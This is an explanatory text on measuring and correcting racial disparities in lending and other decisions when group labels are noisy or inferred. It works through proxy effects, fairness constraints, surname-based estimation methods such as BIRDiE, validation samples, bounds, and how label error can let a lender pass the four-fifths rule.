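A model's predictions can still depend on race when race is left out, because other features can act as proxies. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) describes a model, built on data about crime in US communities, in which a combination of 58 of the 90 inputs was associated with race at a level of at least 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest association for any single input was 0.73. Deleting that input would leave many others that together act as a proxy for race.

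Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method that keeps the other features but removes their role as proxies. The analyst first fits a model that includes race:

y = c + β·x + γ·z + error

Here x is a feature such as neighborhood, and z is 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of A. Because the regression holds race constant, β reflects only how x predicts the outcome among people of the same race. The analyst then sets z to the same value for every prediction, such as B's share of all applicants. Two applicants with the same features get the same prediction whatever their race, and the lender does not need to know a new applicant's race.

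The alternative, banning contentious features such as ZIP codes, also discards whatever they legitimately predict. Pope and Sydnor report that their method can remove proxy effects while predicting more accurately than a model that omits those features. They illustrated the method with data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which uses statistical predictions to direct unemployed Americans to job-search help.

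The method does not make average predictions equal across groups. These averages will still differ if x predicts repayment among people of the same race and the groups differ in x. The method also does not remove the effects of earlier discrimination on x, for example when x includes biased job grades.

### What a noisy label leaves behind

Suppose B applicants are 10 percentage points less likely to be approved than A applicants, and approval otherwise depends only on chance. The lender has a neighborhood feature x equal to B membership (1 for B, 0 for A) plus independent noise with a variance of 0.16. Since B makes up 20% of applicants, membership has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

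The feature is related to approval only through group membership. Let V be the variance in true membership that remains among people whom the regression treats as belonging to the same group. Then

coefficient on x = −10 · V / (V + 0.16)

Without race in the model, V is 0.16 and the coefficient is −5. With true race, V is zero and so is the coefficient.

Now suppose the lender uses the label from the loan example, which is 91% accurate. Among the 1,900 people labelled B, 78.9% truly belong to B, so the variance of membership is 0.789 × 0.211 = 0.166. Among the 8,100 labelled A, 6.2% belong to B, and the variance is 0.058. The average across all applicants is

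V = 0.19 × 0.166 + 0.81 × 0.058 = 0.0785

The coefficient on x is therefore −10 × 0.0785/0.2385 = −3.3, so two thirds of the unwanted weight remains. When the lender sets the label to a common value, the average prediction for B members is still 3.3 points below that for A members, compared with 5 points in the model that ignores race.

The correction removes a smaller share of the weight when the feature is a better proxy for race.

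| Share of the feature's variance due to group membership | Coefficient without race | Coefficient with noisy label | Unwanted weight remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2.0 | −1.1 | 55% |
| 50% | −5.0 | −3.3 | 66% |
| 80% | −8.0 | −6.6 | 83% |

A noisy label therefore helps least with the features that most need correcting. Models with dozens of inputs are especially prone to this problem, because the inputs together can form a strong proxy for the protected attribute even if each is weak alone.

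If the feature also has a legitimate effect, the lender cannot tell how much of the remaining coefficient is unwanted. Suppose each unit of x lowers approval by 2 points among people of the same race. The coefficient is then −7 without controlling for race, −2 controlling for true race and −5.3 controlling for the label. A lender that saw only the change from −7 to −5.3 might conclude that most of the feature's predictive power was legitimate.

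A probability of belonging to B can solve the problem if it is calibrated at every value of x. Among people with the same probability, x then does not help predict who belongs to B, so in the first example the coefficient on x falls to zero. The probability must also vary among people with the same x, for example because their surnames differ, and surnames must not affect approval in any other way. Standard BISG probabilities do not generally meet the calibration condition for features that BISG does not use, such as credit history.

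### Constraints met on the wrong groups

Many training methods instead impose a constraint on the finished model. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. Equality of opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so that, for instance, people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group. Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates as well.

If the lender has only inferred labels, it can enforce these constraints only on the labelled groups. In the loan example, the gap between the labelled groups is 7.3 points, while the true gap is 10. Suppose the trained model closes the labelled gap by using the label, or features that identify the same people, to approve more of the applicants labelled B.

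| Applicants | Number | Approval rate before | Approval rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, labelled B | 1,500 | 60% | 67.3% |
| B, labelled A | 500 | 60% | 60% |
| A, labelled B | 400 | 70% | 77.3% |
| A, labelled A | 7,600 | 70% | 70% |

Both labelled groups now have an approval rate of 69.4%, so the model meets the constraint exactly. But the approval rates for the true groups are 65.5% for B and 70.4% for A, a gap of 4.9 points. The correction didn't help the B members whom the label missed, and it benefited 400 members of A by mistake.

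The mislabelled applicants were typical of their true groups before training, but not afterwards. Training created differential error because the model changed outcomes for people with a particular label. An auditor who measured the gap again with the same label would find none.

If the label's errors are related to approval from the start, the constraint can create a disparity. In the earlier case, both groups had a 70% approval rate, but the label showed a false gap of 3.9 points. Closing that gap in the same way would give B members a 2.7-point advantage.

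Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) give an extreme example in *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information*. A recruiting tool ranks Bob first, then Charles, Alicia and Clair. If a model infers that Charles is a woman and Clair is a man, the ranking appears balanced, with a man at the top and another at the bottom. In fact both women rank below both men. Ghazimatin and colleagues also prove that inferred labels and scores alone are not enough to distinguish a perfectly fair ranking process from a maximally unfair one. They construct one of each that produce exactly the same pattern of scores and labels. Any training method therefore needs some information about the errors in the labels.

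Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, show how badly a model can violate a fairness constraint when group labels are noisy. If a label marks the right number of people as B but misses a quarter of the true members, a model that meets a constraint on the labelled group can violate it by up to 25 percentage points on the true group. The violation will usually be smaller, because this limit assumes the worst possible relationship between the model's decisions and the labelling errors.

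### Training with a margin for error

Wang and colleagues propose two ways to protect the true groups. The first requires the model to satisfy the constraint for every group whose makeup is within a set distance of the labelled group's. The second uses a separate dataset, with both true and noisy labels, to estimate how many people with each label belong to each true group. It then requires the model to satisfy the constraint for every way of distributing people among the true groups that is consistent with those estimates.

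Wang and colleagues tested both methods on the Adult dataset, which covers 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, and on data from 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. For the census data, the model predicted who earned over $50,000, and the constraint was equality of opportunity by race. They moved 10% to 50% of people to a randomly chosen wrong group. Models trained on these noisy groups still met the constraint on them, but violated it more on the true groups as the noise rose. The two robust methods satisfied it on average at every noise level, but made more prediction errors.

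These data contained little disparity to remove. Without a constraint, the census model exceeded the permitted gap by only 2.3 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Training with true race met the constraint and raised the error rate only from 14.5% to 14.6%, so most of the accuracy the robust methods lost came from not knowing people's race.

Elzayn and colleagues extended their method for bounding fairness metrics so that it can be used to train models. Whether the bounds hold depends on the signs of two covariances, which in turn depend on the model's predictions. A training algorithm can therefore require the covariances to have the right signs in the small sample with recorded race. The regression estimate is then an upper bound on the fairness metric, and the algorithm also limits this estimate on the full dataset.

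They trained models to predict turnout among Florida voters, using 150,000 records, of which 1,500 included race. Without a constraint, the model's selection rates and error rates differed by about 14 to 16 points between Black and non-Black voters. The new method met the chosen limit on average in all 12 tests, each of which used a different combination of metric and limit. Training only on the 1,500 records with race never met it, and the second method from Wang and colleagues met it once. On COMPAS, a dataset of 6,128 criminal defendants, with race recorded for a tenth of them, the new method succeeded in 34 of 36 tests.

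Elzayn and colleagues also trained models on labels that marked a voter as Black if the probability exceeded 50%. These models were at least as accurate as those trained with the new method but always had more disparity. The Florida labels were 89% accurate but identified only 33% of Black voters. With such a label, the remedy in the loan table would leave about 7.8 points of a 10-point gap, because two thirds of the people it should help would be labelled as members of the other group.

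The new method's advantage depends on having some recorded race data that represent the population. In simulations with 50 features, 10,000 records with race were not enough to meet the limit without using the probabilities. But if the sample is very small, the covariances may have the right signs in it even when their signs are wrong in the population.

### What a proxy must get right

*Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2022) shows that a proxy can make a fairness constraint work without identifying individuals correctly, as long as it gives the right totals for the groups of people that a model might select. In the paper's setting, one party has race data and builds the proxy, a number for each person predicted from other features. A second party uses the proxy to train a model without seeing anyone's race.

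Suppose a candidate model approves 6,800 of the 10,000 loan applicants, including 1,200 of the 2,000 B members. To meet the condition for demographic parity, the proxy values should add up to 2,000 across all applicants and 1,200 across those approved, which gives the correct approval rate of 60% for B. A proxy of 0.2 for everyone has the right overall total but adds up to 1,360 among approved applicants, implying a rate of 68%. The 91%-accurate label puts 1,900 applicants in B, of whom 1,180 are approved, a rate of 62.1%.

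The totals must be right for every model the training algorithm could choose, because a proxy that is accurate for the current model may fail for the next one. This property is a form of multiaccuracy, which requires predictions to be correct on average within each of many overlapping sets of people. If the proxy's error in each group's rate is at most α for every possible model, then a model that satisfies the constraint with the proxy violates it by at most 2α for the true groups. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) uses a similar condition, called mean consistency, to estimate disparities without bias.

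For demographic parity, a perfect proxy always exists in principle. It is the true probability of belonging to B given all the features the model uses. As with weighting, this works because the model's decisions depend only on those features.

Constraints on error rates are harder because whether a decision is an error also depends on the outcome. Suppose B members repay more often than A members with the same recorded features. Then B members are more common among refused applicants who would have repaid than the probabilities imply. Diana and colleagues show that the true probability is still a perfect proxy for error rates if group membership and the outcome are unrelated among people with the same features. Data that reflect discrimination may violate that condition.

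Their training method does not require knowing the true probability. One algorithm proposes a proxy, and another searches for a model whose errors the proxy would assign to the wrong groups. The first algorithm then revises the proxy, and the process repeats.

Diana and colleagues tested the approach on census survey data from New York State. In one task, models predicted whether each of 101,270 people earned more than $50,000, under a limit on how much error rates could differ between groups. They compared multiaccurate proxies with yes-or-no labels from a standard classifier.

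- **Race (white or non-white).** With the multiaccurate proxy, the difference in error rates was about 0.3 points larger than with true race, and the overall error rate was about 1 point higher. The labels did worse. Replacing them with the proxy could improve accuracy by more than 1 point without increasing the disparity.
- **Age (over or under 40).** The proxy performed almost as well as true age and brought the disparity close to zero. The labels could not bring it below about 1 point.
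- **Sex.** The labels gave the smallest disparity of any proxy in the training data, about 0.25 points, but at a considerable cost in accuracy. At the same disparity, the multiaccurate proxy had an error rate about 1 point lower.

A simple linear regression that predicted group membership as a number often worked nearly as well as the multiaccurate proxy. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping predictions as numbers instead of converting them to labels. The multiaccurate proxy failed on some other tasks, but Diana and colleagues could detect every failure during training. A lender using a proxy that someone else had trained might not notice if its applicants differed from the people in the training data.

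### Privacy and deliberately noisy labels

Better proxies reduce privacy, since a more accurate estimate of someone's race reveals more about that person. One response is to use crude labels, or add noise on purpose, and accept a less precise correction. Wang and colleagues cite three results in support. Lamy and co-authors showed that with two groups, a stricter fairness limit on the noisy groups can be enough to protect the true ones. Mozannar and co-authors found that a model fair to the noisy groups is also fair to the true groups if its predictions do not depend on the protected attribute. Awasthi and co-authors showed that adjusting a finished model with noisy group labels does not increase unfairness under certain independence assumptions.

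These results apply much better to deliberate noise than to inferred race. Suppose a survey randomly reverses a quarter of people's answers about group membership before anyone sees them. No one can be sure of any person's true answer, but the errors are unrelated to address, income or anything else. If the model does not use the altered answers as an input, the errors are also unrelated to its decisions. If group B makes up 20% of applicants, the attenuation factor is 0.35, so a lender could keep the true gap below 2 points by keeping the measured gap below 0.7 points. The lender would need nearly six times as many applicants to measure the true gap as precisely as it could with accurate answers.

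The same noise would make Pope and Sydnor's correction largely ineffective unless the analyst allowed for it. In the neighborhood example, the coefficient on x would be −4.5, so 90% of the unwanted weight would remain. Random noise leaves a gap of zero at zero, as the constraint requires, but it makes race a very weak control.

Crude labels can still reduce disparity, as the results for sex in New York show. But labels inferred from names and addresses lack the main advantage of deliberate noise, because their errors are related to features that the model may use. Adding privacy noise does not fix those errors, so they remain in the system that Meta agreed to build in 2022 to settle a housing discrimination lawsuit. The system compares the racial mix of an ad's viewers with that of the eligible audience. According to Elzayn and colleagues, it uses a version of BISG with differential privacy,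 which adds random noise to limit what the results reveal about any one person.

Noisy labels do not fully protect privacy either. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) points out that inferring a protected attribute gives people a sensitive label they never provided, and that some of these labels are wrong. The paper recommends inference only where an organization already lawfully holds the attribute, or for an audit of its own system that never affects decisions about individuals. Pope and Sydnor's method would still use inferred race to fit the model, but the lender would not need to infer the race of new applicants. Setting a different approval threshold for each inferred group would require a label for every applicant, and a wrong label could decide whether someone got a loan.

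## Correcting or bounding the estimate

An auditor who only wants to measure a gap can use several methods to remove or limit the bias from a noisy label, depending on what information is available. The simplest method uses the label's error rates. Others use the true group of each person in a sample, or a second source of information about everyone's group. An auditor with none of these can still calculate which gaps are consistent with the data.

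### Known error rates

In the loan example, dividing the label-based gap of 7.28 points by the attenuation factor of 0.728 recovers the true gap of 10 points.

The factor depends on B's true share of applicants, which the auditor can work out from the error rates. Call the share π. The label marks 75% of B members and 5% of everyone else as B, and it marks 19% of applicants as B in total, so

0.75·π + 0.05·(1 − π) = 0.19

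This gives π = 0.14/0.70, or 20%. The PPV and NPV follow from that share, and the factor is their sum minus 1. With more than two groups, the auditor solves a set of equations, each setting a labelled group's average outcome equal to a mixture of the true groups' averages.

Error rates usually come from a different population, such as a state's voters, and may not hold for the applicants. If the true specificity is 95%, assuming 97% gives a corrected gap of 9.0 points, and assuming 93% gives 11.3. The corrected gap is much more sensitive to the assumed specificity when B is a small minority. If B makes up 2% of applicants, assuming 96% gives 5.9 points, and assuming 94% gives 34.5. Most people labelled B are then really from A, so a small change in the assumed specificity greatly changes the auditor's estimate of how many of them belong to B.

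Division also fails when the errors are related to the outcome. In the earlier case, the label missed B applicants with high approval rates, and division raised the estimate from 11.2 points to 15.4. Part of the 11.2 points came from the mislabelled applicants' unusual approval rates rather than the true gap, and division enlarges that part too.

The auditor can solve this problem by using separate error rates for approved and refused applicants. In the same case, the label correctly identifies 70% of approved B members and 82.5% of refused ones, and wrongly marks 5% of A members as B in both groups. Of the 6,800 approved applicants, 1,120 are labelled B, so the true number of approved B members is (1,120 − 340)/0.65 = 1,200. The same calculation for the 3,200 refused applicants gives 800. B's approval rate is therefore 60%, which is the correct rate. But to learn these error rates, the auditor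 needs records that contain the label, the true group and the outcome for the same people.

### A validation sample

An auditor with such records can correct the gap without calculating error rates. The auditor draws a random sample of applicants, finds out each applicant's true group, and subtracts the label-based totals from the true totals in that sample. Scaling this difference up to the whole file and adding it to the file's label-based totals gives the corrected figures.

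Suppose the auditor checks 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants in the case above. A typical sample contains 50 B members not labelled B, 36 of whom were approved, and 40 A members labelled B, 28 of whom were approved.

| | Labelled B, full file | Missed B members in sample | A members labelled B in sample | Correction (difference × 10) | Corrected total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,900 | 50 | 40 | +100 | 2,000 |
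| Approved | 1,120 | 36 | 28 | +80 | 1,200 |

The corrected approval rate for B is 60%. Subtracting B's totals from those for all applicants gives 70% for A, so the gap is 10 points. The correction works even though the errors are related to approval, because it uses the actual decisions on the mislabelled applicants.

Adding the file of labels to the sample of 1,000 checked applicants lowers the standard error of the estimate from 3.8 points to about 2.9. Labelling 100,000 applicants instead of 10,000 would lower it only to about 2.8, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of mislabelled people in the sample. Making the estimate much more precise would require checking more applicants or using a more accurate label.

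The method assumes that the checked applicants are a random sample, or at least that the auditor knows each person's chance of selection. Surveys about race often violate this assumption because some people do not answer. If only half of the missed B members responded and everyone else did, the corrected gap would be about 11.8 points, slightly worse than the uncorrected 11.2. The method also assumes that the check reveals the true group, so an auditor who needs to know what race a loan officer perceived cannot rely on self-reports.

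### Why checking only the positive labels is not enough

Farahat used this kind of correction in the study of LinkedIn job postings that a language model had labelled as remote or not. Remote work is not a protected attribute, but an inferred race label can have the same kind of errors.

Precision, the share of positive labels that are right, is a common check on a label, but high precision does not ensure an accurate regression estimate. About 95% of the postings the model labelled remote were remote according to their text, yet the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was 0.086 in log pay, nearly 40% below the corrected figure of about 0.14.

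The problem was that the model missed 55% of remote jobs, according to employers' own entries. Among jobs with a similar chance of being labelled remote, the missed ones paid about 8% more than the ones it identified. The model tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once. Long postings were usually for better-paid jobs.

Farahat changed the labels in several ways to see which errors mattered, using the employers' entries as the truth.

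| Label used in the regression | Estimated gap in log pay |
|---|---|
| Employers' entries | 0.150 |
| Language model | 0.086 |
| Language model, wrong positive labels removed | 0.077 |
| Language model, missed remote jobs added | 0.153 |
| Language model, same number of missed jobs but chosen at random | 0.128 |

Correcting the positive labels did not help, but adding the missed jobs removed the bias. About two-thirds of the bias came from which jobs the model missed rather than how many it missed.

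Checking both labelled groups is harder than checking precision alone, because the missed cases are scattered through a much larger group. Farahat's sample of 650 postings covered both labels at every level of the estimated probability of a remote label, with extra checks where errors would affect the estimate most. Each checked posting counted for more in groups with few checks, and in one group it represented about 300 postings. The corrected coefficient was about 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.08 to 0.19. That interval includes the uncorrected estimate of 0.086, so 650 checks left the size of the bias very uncertain. Farahat estimates that reaching a standard error of 0.03 for the effect among remote jobs would take 2,100 to 3,000 checks with this label, or about 1,500 with a version that also used the posting's location.

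People who check labels can introduce their own errors. Farahat had a person and a language model read each posting with the pay hidden. In an earlier round, the person could see the salary, and the person's remote labels were then about three times as strongly related to pay. This difference is only suggestive because the sample had just 200 postings. The employers' entries also contained errors. When the model labelled a job remote and the employer's entry disagreed, the posting's text supported the model 86% of the time.

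In a precision check of a race label, the auditor surveys only the people labelled Black. This shows how many of them are Black, but it misses the Black people labelled white, who may live in richer areas and have higher approval rates. In the loan example, only 6% of the applicants labelled A belong to B, so checking 500 of them would find about 31 missed members of B. The auditor could find more with the same number of checks by sampling more heavily in neighborhoods where many B members live, but would then need to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

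Whether wrong positive labels or missed group members cause more of the bias depends on their ratio and on whether the errors are random. Farahat considers a group that makes up 3% of the population, with a label that misses half its members. If the errors are random, wrong positive labels cause most of the bias unless missed members outnumber them by more than about 33 to 1. If the missed members' outcomes instead differ from those of identified members by half the true gap, in the direction that shrinks the estimate, that threshold falls to about 1.4 to 1. An auditor who has checked only the positive labels cannot tell which situation applies.

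### A second label

Sometimes the auditor cannot learn anyone's true group but has two imperfect measures of it. Economists often use one such measure as an instrument for the other. An instrument is a variable that is related to the true value, unrelated to the errors in the main measure, and connected to the outcome only through the true value.

Using a second measurement to correct the estimate works well for a numerical variable with classical error. Suppose two interviewers score each person's skin tone independently. The covariance of wages with the second score equals the true slope times the variance of true skin tone. The covariance of the two scores equals the variance of true skin tone, because the interviewers' errors are unrelated. Dividing the first covariance by the second gives the true slope.

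With a two-group label, the same method overstates the gap. Suppose the auditor in the loan example has two labels, each with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%, whose errors are independent of each other and of approval. The instrumental estimate of the true 10-point gap is then 10/0.70 = 14.3 points, while ordinary regression gives 7.3. The instrument isolates differences in true group membership, but the method divides by the resulting differences in the first label. When the share of true B members rises from 0% to 100%, the share labelled B rises only from 5% to 75%, so the method divides by 70 points instead of 100.

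Kane, Rouse and Staiger point out in *Estimating Returns to Schooling When Schooling is Misreported* (1999) that this overstatement depends only on the errors in the main label. A more accurate second label would make the estimate more precise but still give 14.3. With two groups and no controls, the true gap usually lies between the ordinary and instrumental estimates, but with more categories it may not. Kane and colleagues estimate that errors in reported schooling could make instrumental estimates of the return to a year of education 34% too high with one instrument and 10% too low with another.

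Their solution uses all the information in the two labels. The next table shows what the auditor would see.

| First label | Second label | Applicants | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 1,145 | 60.2% |
| B | A | 755 | 65.0% |
| A | B | 755 | 65.0% |
| A | A | 7,345 | 69.8% |

The table contains seven independent numbers: the four approval rates and three of the four counts (the fourth follows from the total). The auditor can therefore solve for the seven unknowns, which are two error rates for each label, B's share of applicants and the two true approval rates. Comparing only the applicants whom both labels place in the same group gives a gap of 9.7 points, which is close to the true gap.

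Kane and colleagues applied the method to Americans who finished high school in 1972 and found that self-reports of bachelor's degrees were more accurate than data from a study of their college transcripts. Official records are therefore not always a safe standard for checking self-reports.

The two labels' errors must be independent among people of the same true group. Two race labels that both rely on surnames fail this condition because they tend to misclassify the same people. If the second label repeated every error in the first, the instrumental estimate would fall from 14.3 to 7.3, the same as the ordinary regression estimate. If the labels shared only some errors, the estimate could be anywhere between those values. Kane and colleagues show that researchers can test the independence assumptions by adding other variables, such as test scores. Frazis and Loewenstein (2002), in *Estimating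 Linear Regressions with Mismeasured, Possibly Endogenous, Binary Explanatory Variables*, propose a related test of whether the instrumental results are compatible with separate bounds on the error rates.

### Surnames as an instrument for race

A surname can also serve as an instrument for race. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) uses surnames this way in Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), which starts from BISG probabilities.

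Suppose that in one neighborhood, 80% of applicants with one surname belong to B, and 20% of those with another surname do. The lender approves 62% of applicants with the first surname and 68% of those with the second. If surnames matter only because they are related to race, a 60-point increase in B's share lowers approval by 6 points. Approval would therefore fall by 10 points, from 70% to 60%, if B's share rose from 0% to 100%. Unlike the instrumental estimate from two labels, this calculation divides by the difference in true group shares, so it does not overstate the gap.

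A real neighborhood has many surnames and several racial groups, and solving the equations directly can give impossible answers, such as a negative approval rate. BIRDiE avoids this by estimating approval rates by race from people's current race probabilities, then updating each person's probabilities using the decision that person received, and repeating until the estimates settle. If the current approval rates are 60% for B and 70% for A, a refused applicant's probability of belonging to B rises from 50% to 57%, because refusals are more common in B. The method can also share information between neighborhoods, which helps where a group has few members.

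McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on a million North Carolina voters whose race was on record. The share registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than among white voters.

| Method | Estimated gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Recorded race | 54.6 |
| Weighting by BISG probabilities | 24.1 |
| Most likely race | 32.5 |
| BIRDiE | 48.5 |

BIRDiE removed about 80% of the error from weighting in this comparison, and up to 84% across the tests. For Hispanic, Asian and Native American voters, all the methods had fairly small errors, so BIRDiE had less error to remove. More detailed addresses made little difference. McCartan and colleagues conclude that the probabilities need to be calibrated but not highly precise.

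The key assumption is that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same area and share any other recorded characteristics. Unlike weighting, this allows race itself to affect the outcome, but the assumption fails if decision-makers react to names. Suppose the lender in the example also has an approval rate 5 percentage points lower for applicants with the first surname, whatever their race. If the two surnames are equally common, the true gap grows to 13 points, but the surname calculation gives 18.3. An auditor looking for discrimination against people with ethnic names therefore has reason to distrust the method.

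The assumption can also fail because racial categories are broad. An Asian American named Gupta is likely to have a higher income than the average Asian American, so the surname helps predict loan approval even within the same racial category. McCartan and colleagues suggest grouping surnames by national origin and controlling for the group. If the estimate hardly changes, the assumption is more plausible, but no test can confirm it without data on race.

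BIRDiE can also estimate gaps among people with similar creditworthiness. The auditor first applies it to a measure of creditworthiness, then uses the updated race probabilities to study approval at each level of that measure. This requires surnames to be unrelated to both creditworthiness and approval within each race and area.

Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, propose a simpler version for lenders. They regress approval on the race probabilities, or fit the same model by maximum likelihood. As the two-neighborhood example showed, this regression misestimates the disparity if the probabilities use addresses and living in a poorer area lowers everyone's chance of approval. Fisher and colleagues therefore calculate the probabilities from surnames alone. They also start from racial shares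 that vary with income, which should match loan applicants better than the shares in the general population.

In a partly simulated test based on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, weighting with the standard racial shares gave a typical error of 10.6 percentage points in the ratio of Black to white approval rates, and this approach reduced it to 2.2. The comparison changed both the estimation method and the racial shares, so the regression does not account for all of the improvement. Leaving out addresses makes the estimate less precise, and it does not remove the influence of neighborhoods if, within a racial group, people with different surnames tend to live in different places.

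### Bounds from a label

An auditor who does not trust any of these assumptions can report a range. Bollinger's 1996 bounds assume only that the errors in a two-group label are nondifferential and that the label is better than guessing. The lower limit is the label-based gap, 7.3 points in the loan example. The more errors the label has, the larger the true gap must be to produce 7.3 points. The upper limit is the gap at which group membership would have to explain all the variation in the outcome.

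Let g be the label-based gap, P the share of people labelled B, and R² the share of the outcome's variance that the label explains. With no controls, the upper limit is the larger of

P·(g/R²) + (1 − P)·g  and  (1 − P)·(g/R²) + P·g

In the loan example, the label explains only about 0.4% of the variance in approval, and the upper limit is more than 1,500 percentage points. That limit is useless, because a gap between two approval rates cannot exceed 100 points. The upper limit is also likely to be loose for pay, which usually varies much more within groups than between them.

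Even rough knowledge of the error rates greatly narrows the range. If the auditor knows that the sensitivity is at least 70% and the specificity at least 93%, the true gap must be between 7.3 and 11.5 points. These bounds still require the errors to be nondifferential.

### Bounds from probabilities

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2021), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider an auditor with one dataset that links outcomes to proxies for race, such as names and addresses, and another that links the same proxies to race. They prove that the auditor generally cannot determine the gap in outcomes between racial groups from these data, however many records there are, and they calculate every value of the gap that is consistent with the data.

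Among people with the same proxies, let p be the share who belong to B and q the share approved. The share who both belong to B and are approved is at most the smaller of p and q, and at least the larger of p + q − 1 and zero. Summing these limits over all values of the proxies gives the range for B's approval rate, and A's rate then follows from the totals.

In the first case of the two-neighborhood example, B makes up 10% of applicants in the first neighborhood, where 69% of all applicants are approved, and 50% in the second, where 65% are approved. In the first neighborhood, the lender could have approved anywhere from none to all of the B applicants. In the second, it must have approved at least 30% of them, because there are too few A applicants to account for all the approvals. B's overall approval rate could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 100%, and B's rate minus A's could be anywhere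 from −60 to +47 points. That range contains the true difference of −10 points but is too wide to be of much use.

The range shrinks when the proxies nearly determine race. If B made up 2% of one neighborhood and 98% of the other, and each group's true approval rate stayed the same, the gap would have to be between −13.6 and −5.6 points. The range is also narrow when nearly everyone with the same proxies gets the same decision.

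Kallus and colleagues found both wide and narrow ranges in real data. For US mortgage applications, they used the applicant's county and income as proxies for race, and the ranges for racial gaps in approval were so wide that they all included zero. Sampling error was small compared with the width of the ranges, so more applications would not have helped. Surnames would have made the proxies more informative, but the mortgage data did not include them.

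Their other study concerned an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,891 patients. Genetic variants are strong proxies for both race and the right dose. The bounds showed that among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was less likely to recommend one for Asian patients than for others. Even with the patients' other medications as an additional proxy, the bounds did not establish the direction of the difference between Black and white patients.

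Further assumptions narrow the range. Suppose the auditor in the two-neighborhood example assumes that B applicants never do better than A applicants from the same neighborhood. The gap is then at least as large as the weighted estimate of −1.9 points, and the range becomes −60 to −1.9. But this assumes the direction of a difference that the auditor may be trying to detect. In the study of tax audits, a sample with recorded race supported the assumptions about signs that the bracketing required.

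Another approach is to assume a limit on how wrong the race probabilities could be. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) shows that the bias of a weighted estimate depends on the average error in the probabilities among people with each outcome. The auditor chooses a plausible range for these errors and calculates the resulting range for the gap. The method also works for measures such as false negative rates, and the paper applies it to an algorithm that guides osteoporosis treatment.

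Suppose the probabilities of belonging to B add up to 1,280 among 6,800 approved applicants and 720 among 3,200 refused ones. The weighted approval rates are 64% for B and 69% for A, a gap of 5 points. Suppose also that the average probability could be wrong by up to 2 percentage points in either direction among the approved, and likewise among the refused. The true gap could then be anywhere from 10.7 points against B to 0.4 points in its favor, so even small errors in the probabilities can leave it unclear whether a gap exists.

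### Correcting noisy controls

Corrections for controls use similar information. If the auditor knows a test score's reliability within groups, dividing the slope on the score by that reliability removes the under-adjustment. In the pay example with no discrimination, the raw gap was $5,000, the groups' average scores differed by one point, and the slope was $3,500 per point. With a reliability of 0.7, the corrected slope is $5,000 and the adjusted gap is zero. Assuming a reliability of 0.8 would leave a false gap of $625, while assuming 0.6 would produce a false advantage of $833 for group B.

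Researchers who have a second test score do not need to assume a reliability. If the errors in the two scores are classical and independent, using one score as an instrument for the other gives the correct slope. The method is less safe for controls recorded in categories, such as years of schooling, because their errors are not classical.

Jerzak and Jessee warn that an instrument over-corrects the slope on a score if researchers have rescaled the score to a standard deviation of 1. If the score's reliability is 0.7, the corrected slope is about 20% too large. They propose splitting the questions behind the score into two halves and using the correlation between the halves to correct the slope. The over-correction matters if the score measures the protected attribute, such as skin tone. If the score is a control, rescaling does not affect the adjusted gap, because it changes the slope and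 the difference in average scores by offsetting amounts.

Latent-variable models treat the construct, such as skill, as unobserved. They jointly estimate how each test question depends on skill and how pay depends on skill and group. Junker and colleagues' analysis of literacy and wages took this approach. Jerzak and Jessee regard joint estimation as the best option when it is feasible. They criticize a common shortcut in which researchers fit the test model without the outcome, draw random plausible values of skill from it, run the regression on each set of values and average the results. The random draws add noise to the skill measure, so the shortcut can cause more bias than ignoring the measurement error.

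None of these corrections can remove the error that arises when a test understates one group's skills. Repeated scores would be consistent and appear reliable, but the difference between the groups' average scores would still be wrong.

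## What label error means for fairness audits

Many audits end in a verdict, such as whether a lender meets a fixed threshold. A noisy label can change that verdict even when everything else in the audit is accurate.

### How a failing lender can pass

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb from US employment testing. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is a sign of possible discrimination if it is less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. Lenders calculate the same ratio between groups for loan approvals and call it the adverse impact ratio.

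Suppose a lender approves 45% of B applicants and 60% of A applicants. The ratio is 0.75, so the lender fails. Now suppose the auditor has only the label from the loan example. The 1,900 applicants labelled B include 1,500 true members of B and 400 members of A. The lender approved 675 of the former and 240 of the latter, for a total of 915, or 48.2%. The same calculation for the 8,100 applicants labelled A gives 59.1%. The ratio is now 0.815, so the lender passes.

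With this label, a lender passes whenever the true ratio is above about 0.73. Weighting by probabilities can also make the measured ratio higher than the true one. If the probabilities explained 60% of the variation in group membership, as in the study of tax audits, and were related to approval only through group membership, the weighted ratio would be 0.85.

Auditors often also require a gap to be statistically significant. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 45% and 60%, an auditor needs about 540 applications with accurate records and about 1,060 with the label. With only 540 applications and the label, the chance is about 51%, so a finding of no significant disparity at a small lender is weak evidence that none exists.

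Both problems are worse for smaller minorities. The table keeps the label's sensitivity at 75% and its specificity at 95%.

| Share of applicants in B | Lowest true ratio that passes | Applications needed, compared with accurate records |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.73 | 2.0 times as many |
| 10% | 0.67 | 2.4 times as many |
| 5% | 0.54 | 3.3 times as many |
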